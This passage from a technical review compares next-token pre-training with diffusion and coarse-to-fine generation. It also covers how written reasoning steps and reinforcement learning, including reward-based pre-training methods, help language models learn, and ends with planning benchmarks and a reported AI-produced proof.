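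The method is also faster than diffusion because it needs few passes, and the early ones handle only a few codes. It generated text 10 times as fast as the strongest diffusion model on web text, 21 times as fast on a collection of news sentences, and 31 times as fast on news summaries, with similar or better quality.

The comparison with next-token prediction is closer. On summaries, Next-Concept Modeling scored 28.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary, against 24.4 for a next-token model. On German-to-English translation, the next-token model scored higher, with 25.2 against 22.6 on BLEU, a similar measure. Next-Concept Modeling caught up only by generating several translations and keeping the one most similar to the others, which took 132 passes instead of 11. These models have about 100 million parameters and a separate set of codes for each dataset. The paper's samples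 of free writing contain fluent phrases but don't form coherent passages, so the approach is a long way from a general language model.

### General benchmarks

Diffusion models have reached commercial scale, where their main selling point is speed. DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes each and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on a single graphics processor, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). Its quality is lower than Gemma 4's. On MMLU-Pro, DiffusionGemma scored 77.6% and Gemma 4 scored 82.6%, according to NVIDIA's developer page *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition that rewards long reasoning, the same page gives scores of 69.1% and 88.3%.

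The model that led on Sudoku and Countdown was 19 points behind on competition mathematics. A flexible order helps with puzzles that fit in one short block. A long solution is already written in an order that makes each step easy, and a left-to-right model can follow that order.

Mercury 3, which the start-up Inception released in October 2026, is stronger. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes it as the most capable diffusion language model so far, and reports that it beats two fast, cheap models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, across a range of benchmarks and generates 1,068 tokens a second, four to eight times as many as they do. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places Mercury 3 level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's low- and mid-tier models, so the strongest left-to-right models remain ahead. Inception says that Mercury 3 is more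 than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, and takes the improvement as evidence that diffusion models get better with scale, as next-token models do.

Diffusion models seem to depart from left-to-right order on ordinary tasks too. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, found that the model predicts the length of its response early, goes back to correct itself, and writes code out of order. A left-to-right model can't do any of these within its visible answer, though it can write a correction afterwards. But the benchmark scores don't show that these behaviors improve the answers.

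### What it costs to learn every order

Training a diffusion model from scratch takes many passes over the same text. Kumbong and colleagues report that strong diffusion models with around 100 million parameters processed more than 500 billion tokens of web text. On news sentences, the diffusion models processed 66 billion tokens and Next-Concept Modeling 13.4 billion. They suggest that a single fixed order, from coarse to fine, is easier to learn than many different orders. In a completed Sudoku grid of 81 cells, any subset of the other 80 cells can be the context for a given cell, so each cell has 2⁸⁰ possible contexts, or about 10²⁴, and training can only sample them. A next-token model has the same context for a given cell on every pass over the grid.

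Developers avoid most of this extra computation by starting from a next-token model. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning the finished Gemma 4 on less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4 was trained on. The technical report says that this approach is common and that it gives up some quality to save a lot of computation. Because DiffusionGemma's abilities depend on next-token pre-training, its results can't show what masked pre-training would achieve at the same scale.

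When generating text, a left-to-right model stores its computations on earlier tokens and reuses them, whereas a diffusion model has to process the whole block again on every pass because any position may have changed. Using fewer passes saves time, but the model then fills more positions at once, choosing each token without taking into account the others chosen in the same pass. The technical report acknowledges that this can produce local inconsistencies and grammatical conflicts.

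Generating text in blocks also limits how much a flexible order can help with long-range dependencies. DiffusionGemma finishes one block of 256 tokens before it starts the next, so it writes the blocks of a longer text from left to right. Trainin and colleagues examined the effect by splitting a ten-node path into two blocks of five. The diffusion model filled the first block forward, because the end of the path near the goal wasn't available yet, and worked backward only in the second. If a story's ending explains a betrayal in an earlier block, the model has to write the betrayal first, as a next-token model does.

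## Can training on reasoning supply what next-token pre-training lacks?

Training on reasoning can supply much of what next-token pre-training lacks, at least for problems with checkable answers. When the training text includes intermediate steps, next-token prediction can teach tasks that it otherwise fails to teach. Reinforcement learning then makes a model much more likely to write such steps. But it mostly strengthens methods that the model already uses some of the time, so the results still depend heavily on pre-training.

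### One hard prediction or several easy ones

The parity problem, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, shows why intermediate steps help. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) uses a harder version in which only half of the digits count and the network has to find out which. For example, if digits 2, 3, 5 and 8 of the string 10101101 count, their values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The number of 1s is odd, so the answer is 1.

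If the training text gives only the string and the answer, the network has to identify all four positions at once, because if it misses even one it can do no better than chance. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

Wies and colleagues add the parities of pairs to the text, which becomes "10101101 1 0 1":

| Token to predict | What it depends on | Value |
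|---|---|---|
| Parity of the first pair | Digits 2 and 3, which are 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Parity of the second pair | Digits 5 and 8, which are 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Answer | The two parities just written | 1 |

Each token now has its own loss and depends on only two earlier tokens. Even with 32 digits, the network has only 496 possible pairs to search for each of the opening steps. Teacher forcing helps here because the network can practise the last step with correct inputs before it has learned the earlier ones. Unlike on path-star graphs, where the revealed tokens let the network skip the useful work, every step here is useful and comes before the tokens that depend on it.

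For a simple recurrent network, Wies and colleagues prove that the number of training updates needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string when the text includes the steps. Without the steps it grows exponentially, at least for training that uses the exact gradient over all possible strings. They found the same gap in a transformer, which learned the 32-digit task easily with the steps but had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates without them. The result extends to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, since the text can include the output of every logic gate in the calculation.

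They also show that the chance of a wrong final answer when the network reads its own steps is at most the sum of its error rates on the separate steps under teacher forcing. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% on each, that is at most 1.5%.

Written-out steps can make up for a very weak network. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, points out that in next-token training every written step serves both as a label to predict and as an input to later predictions. Malach proves that for any efficiently computable function, there is some set of written-out calculations from which even a linear model can learn to approximate it. In an experiment, a network with no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples and got 96.9% of new products exactly right. GPT-4, then the leading model, got 5.3%.

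Training on reasoning still requires someone to supply the intermediate calculations. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its length complexity, and shows that reducing it makes each step harder to learn. A model that combines k digits at a time needs about n/k steps to find the parity of n digits, but the computation needed to learn a single step grows exponentially with k.

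Written steps also give a model more computation before it answers, which could explain the benefit without any change in what it learns. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, separated the two explanations by fine-tuning Gemma-3 4B on the same school mathematics problems with differently written solutions. They also restricted how many parameters training could adjust, and recorded the smallest number that reached a common accuracy on the training problems:

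| What comes before the answer | Accuracy on new problems | Adjustable parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.9% | 5.2 billion |
| Filler text | 16.5% | 2.7 billion |
| Short, equation-style working | 44.6% | 533 million |
| One or two sentences of explanation | 59.0% | 3.9 million |
| The same explanation with eight irrelevant steps | 23.0% | 2.0 billion |
| Full working, 222 tokens on average | 67.5% | 2.1 million |
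| Longer working from a stronger model, 651 tokens | 66.7% | 2.6 million |

Filler text added computation but barely improved accuracy, and tripling the length of good reasoning did not improve it. Relevant steps made the task simpler to learn, reducing the number of parameters that training had to change by a factor of about 2,500.

### When most of the text leaves the steps out

Ordinary text usually contains the result of someone's thinking but not the thinking itself. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, built a small version of this problem. A transformer had to find the parity of all 50 digits in a binary string. In 25% of the training texts, the answer came at the end of a running parity (1, 1, 0, 1 for the string 1011). The other 75% gave only the answer.

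After next-token training on more than 10 million of these texts, the model had learned the method but still scored at chance when it always chose its most likely token. When it sampled tokens from its probabilities, it wrote out the running parity 25% of the time and answered correctly, and it guessed the other 75% of the time. Its accuracy was therefore 25% + 75% × 1/2, or 62.5%.

Choosing the most likely token failed because of how the two kinds of text begin. A running parity always starts with a copy of the first digit, and a bare answer matches that digit half the time. After writing the first digit, a well-calibrated model stops with probability 60% and continues with probability 40%. Choosing the most likely token therefore makes it stop, with an answer that is right only by chance. It continues only if more than a third of the texts write out the steps. The next-token objective is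 working as intended here, because it rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in the text, including the proportion of guesses.

Reinforcement learning increases the share of long answers. In the simplest form that Tsilivis and colleagues tried, the model writes many answers and is then trained on the correct ones with ordinary next-token prediction. Answers that compute the running parity are always correct, while guesses are correct only half the time, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 25 / (25 + 37.5), or 40%, which is above the threshold. The odds of a long answer double in every round, so even if only 1% of texts had included the steps, six rounds would be enough. In the experiments, accuracy jumped from chance to 100% after very little reinforcement learning.

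The same pattern appeared in small transformers trained to multiply five-digit numbers, whose accuracy rose from almost 0% to 100%. It also appeared in Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning on school mathematics in which only 5% of the solutions showed working. The method failed on seven-digit numbers when 10% of the texts showed working, because the models had not learned to produce solutions with working during next-token training, so there was nothing to amplify.

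### Credit for the whole answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole answer itself and a single reward applies to every token in it:

loss = −R × [ln P(y₁ | question) + ln P(y₂ | question, y₁) + …]

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the model's own tokens, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the opening of a proof commits the model to an approach that fails 300 tokens later, R is 0 and the opening gets no reinforcement. Under teacher forcing, the model never meets the consequences of a bad opening, because the training text carries on from a good one.

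The signal is also crude. Rewarding a correct answer reinforces the irrelevant and mistaken steps in the attempt along with the useful ones, and only averaging over many attempts separates them. On the path-star task, a reward would add little by itself, because the next-token loss already specifies the right first step exactly. Letting the model write before it answers helps, since it can then trace the path back from the goal in words and be rewarded when the trace leads to the right answer.

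Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse path-finding by a network that has to learn the graph from example paths. One of their graphs represents Blocksworld, a standard planning test. Each point is an arrangement of coloured blocks and each edge is a legal move. They assume that the network bases each move only on the goal and its current position, which their one-layer transformers largely did. When trained on a fixed set of paths, the best such network copies the frequencies of the moves in them. If seven of ten examples with a given goal and position went to B and three to C, it chooses B 70% of the time. For a goal and position that never occurred together, its choice is arbitrary, even if the examples contain enough separate links to work out the route.

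They prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 has the same loss as next-token training on the correct paths that the model generates. Its advantage is that, as the model improves, it finds paths that weren't in the original examples, and these become training data. But the model also settles on fewer and fewer paths, even after it solves every training problem. A penalty for drifting from the original model preserves some variety but lowers accuracy.

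Fixed examples have another weakness in planning, where a problem may have many valid plans. *CARL*, a 2026 study of planning with language models, found that reinforcement learning improved planning more than fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own solutions. The study attributes this partly to those solutions leaving out the reasoning and partly to each problem having only one valid plan in the training data, which a model may memorise.

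### Does reward teach anything new?

*SETA* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. On one task that involved setting up web server software, the original model passed one of eight checks. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it used 11 times as many tokens and still passed only one. The reward-trained model passed all eight, and its reasoning responded to the error messages. This is a single illustrative task, but it suggests that a model also has to learn what to reason about.

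*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, finding that the base model, given enough samples, would already produce the solutions of reward-trained models. The range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed as reinforcement learning went on. The six algorithms tested also fell well short of drawing out everything the base model could do. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, added new reasoning patterns.

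The parity experiments fit this account, since the base model already knew the method. The school mathematics experiments are less clear. There the model became more accurate than one fine-tuned entirely on worked solutions, and its later answers looked unlike the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on its original pre-training. If so, reinforcement learning had again brought out an ability learned through next-token prediction. The six algorithms date from early 2025 or before, and much longer training might extend a model's range further than they did.

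Pre-training therefore matters even to those who expect most of the improvement to come from reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats pre-training as setting the range of answers from which reinforcement learning starts to explore, and modifies the next-token loss to change that range.

### Rewarding thought during pre-training

Reinforcement learning usually needs problems with known answers, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. Several methods instead use the next part of a text as the known answer. Quiet-STaR, from 2024, trained a model to write short hidden rationales as it read ordinary text, and rewarded the rationales that made the following text easier to predict.

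Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have the model reason at length and then guess how the text continues. The reward is

r = 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the improvement in probability:

r = ln P(next token | earlier text, thought) − ln P′(next token | earlier text)

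where P′ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that answers without a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or 1.10. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward.

The two rewards favour different behaviour when more than one next token is plausible. If "the" comes next 60% of the time and "a" 40%, a model that earns 1 for each correct guess does best by always guessing "the", so it loses the calibrated probabilities that ordinary pre-training produces. RLP rewards a thought by how much it reduces next-token loss, so it keeps the original goal and changes how the model reaches it.

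Both teams started from models that had already finished ordinary pre-training. Dong and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model that developers had also trained to reason, and ran 1,000 updates on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used 1 billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages, with a reward on one randomly chosen token per document. Their smaller model was Qwen3-1.7B, which had no reasoning training. The table gives test scores in percent, on different tests for the two models:

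| Starting model | Extra training | Score | Score after the same later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B reasoning model | None | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| 14B reasoning model | Next-token, same text | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| 14B reasoning model | Reinforcement Pre-Training | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Next-token, same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

The model probably scored 10.7 because more next-token training on finished solutions destroyed its habit of reasoning first, so that score is a weak baseline. The model with no extra training is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it of about five points is roughly ten of the 200 test questions. Reinforcement Pre-Training also raised the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, from 41.6% to 45.1% on the broadest set of uncertain tokens and from 20.4% to 23.8% on the hardest. Without the extra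 training, the model predicted only 3.3% of the broadest set correctly when it had to reason before each guess.

RLP's lead over next-token training came mostly from science questions, where it averaged 39.7 against 32.0. In mathematics the scores were 31.7 and 30.8. RLP still led when the next-token model trained on 35 times as much text to match RLP's computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with later training, but RLP's overall lead halved after that training, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

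RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter model from 42.8 to 61.3. After later training, the RLP model led by 4.8 points in mathematics and 5.6 in science, but it trailed by 2.0 points under a second method of scoring the science tests.

Both rewards depend on a very short stretch of text, often a single token. A model can use facts from many pages back in its reasoning, so these methods may improve its use of distant text, but they don't train it to prepare for a distant ending. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a longer target, rewarding reasoning about the next segment of the text.

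### The same loss on different text

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue that pre-training and reinforcement learning don't need different algorithms. For a suitable choice of reward, reinforcement learning is next-token training on the model's own successful answers. One weighted loss then covers every stage:

loss = −(1/T) × sum over tokens of w · ln P(token | earlier tokens)

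where T is the number of tokens outside the prompts. The weight w is 1 for ordinary text, 0 for the words of a question, and 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct answer, w is 1 divided by the share of attempts that succeeded. If two of eight attempts are right, each counts four times, so a hard question has as much influence as an easy one.

This shifts the dispute over next-token prediction from the training method to who wrote the text and why it was chosen. Training on a model's own successful answers uses the same logarithmic loss on each token as pre-training. It also uses teacher forcing, since the model reads its finished answer while training on it. Web text shows the results other writers reached, whereas in a model's own successful answer the early tokens led to the result in an order that model could follow.

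The weighting also shows where the method stops. If every attempt fails, all the weights are 0 and the question teaches nothing. When a model succeeds with probability p and gets N attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 15% for a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and 1.6% for one that succeeds once in a thousand.

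Song and colleagues tested whether the stages of training should overlap. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, 510 million tokens of worked reasoning puzzles, and then puzzles with rewards (reinforcement learning). Mixing the worked puzzles into the last part of pre-training, and again into reinforcement learning, gave higher final accuracy than running the stages one after another, and better results on puzzles larger than any in training. Staged training was still more accurate at medium amounts of compute. Before reinforcement learning, the best staged model was more accurate than every mixed one on the basic puzzles, so accuracy at that point poorly predicted what a model could still learn.

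In a 760-million-parameter model trained on real mathematics problems, mixing in other text barely changed mathematical accuracy and lowered coding accuracy. It helped the model retain what it had learned before, and models trained with the added text did better when all the models were later trained on coding with rewards. The experiments are small, and most use rewards for only one kind of task at a time, so they don't show how a large commercial model would respond.

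### Long, consistent work by current systems

The strongest current models can keep many parts of a problem consistent, but not reliably. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about topology, with tasks on order, separation, enclosure and knots. Its problems aren't long documents, but each one requires a model to combine many parts into a consistent whole. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the best averages on the main set:

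| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, easy | 81.9% | 99.9% |
| Planning, hard | 17.7% | not given |
| Planning, all levels | 49.8% | not given |
| Reasoning, easy | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Reasoning, all levels | 59.5% | not given |

On the full set, every model did worse at planning than at reasoning. The open models tested through hosted services each solved at most 1% of the planning tasks on average, barely more than the 0.5% solved by making random legal moves. The steep fall in scores from easy to hard problems resembles the path-finding results, in which small networks learned short searches but failed at longer ones.

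A long mathematical proof is a stricter test, because one wrong step can invalidate all of it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal system produced the proof, which also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's claim to the $1 million prize depends on a controversial loophole, but that dispute is about which version of the problem the proof solves.

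The proof shows that a complete system built on a language model can produce a long, consistent argument. If OpenAI pre-trained the model mainly to predict the next token, as developers usually do, the proof also refutes the strongest form of the criticism, that such pre-training rules out long, consistent work. Under LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, a long flawless proof would be extremely unlikely unless the system could find and discard its mistakes.

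The proof can't show how much of this ability came from pre-training. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the system used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for a single agent if all of them ran throughout. Written reasoning, rewards for correct answers and many attempts could each make up for a weakness in the pre-trained model. The proof also doesn't show whether another pre-training objective would have reached the same ability with less text or computation, or how far ahead the model plans without writing anything down.

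A finished model's performance can be misleading about its pre-training, as the 50-digit parity model shows. After next-token training the model scored no better than chance, and after a little reinforcement learning its score was perfect. Next-token training had taught it the method but left it unable to answer, which neither score shows on its own.
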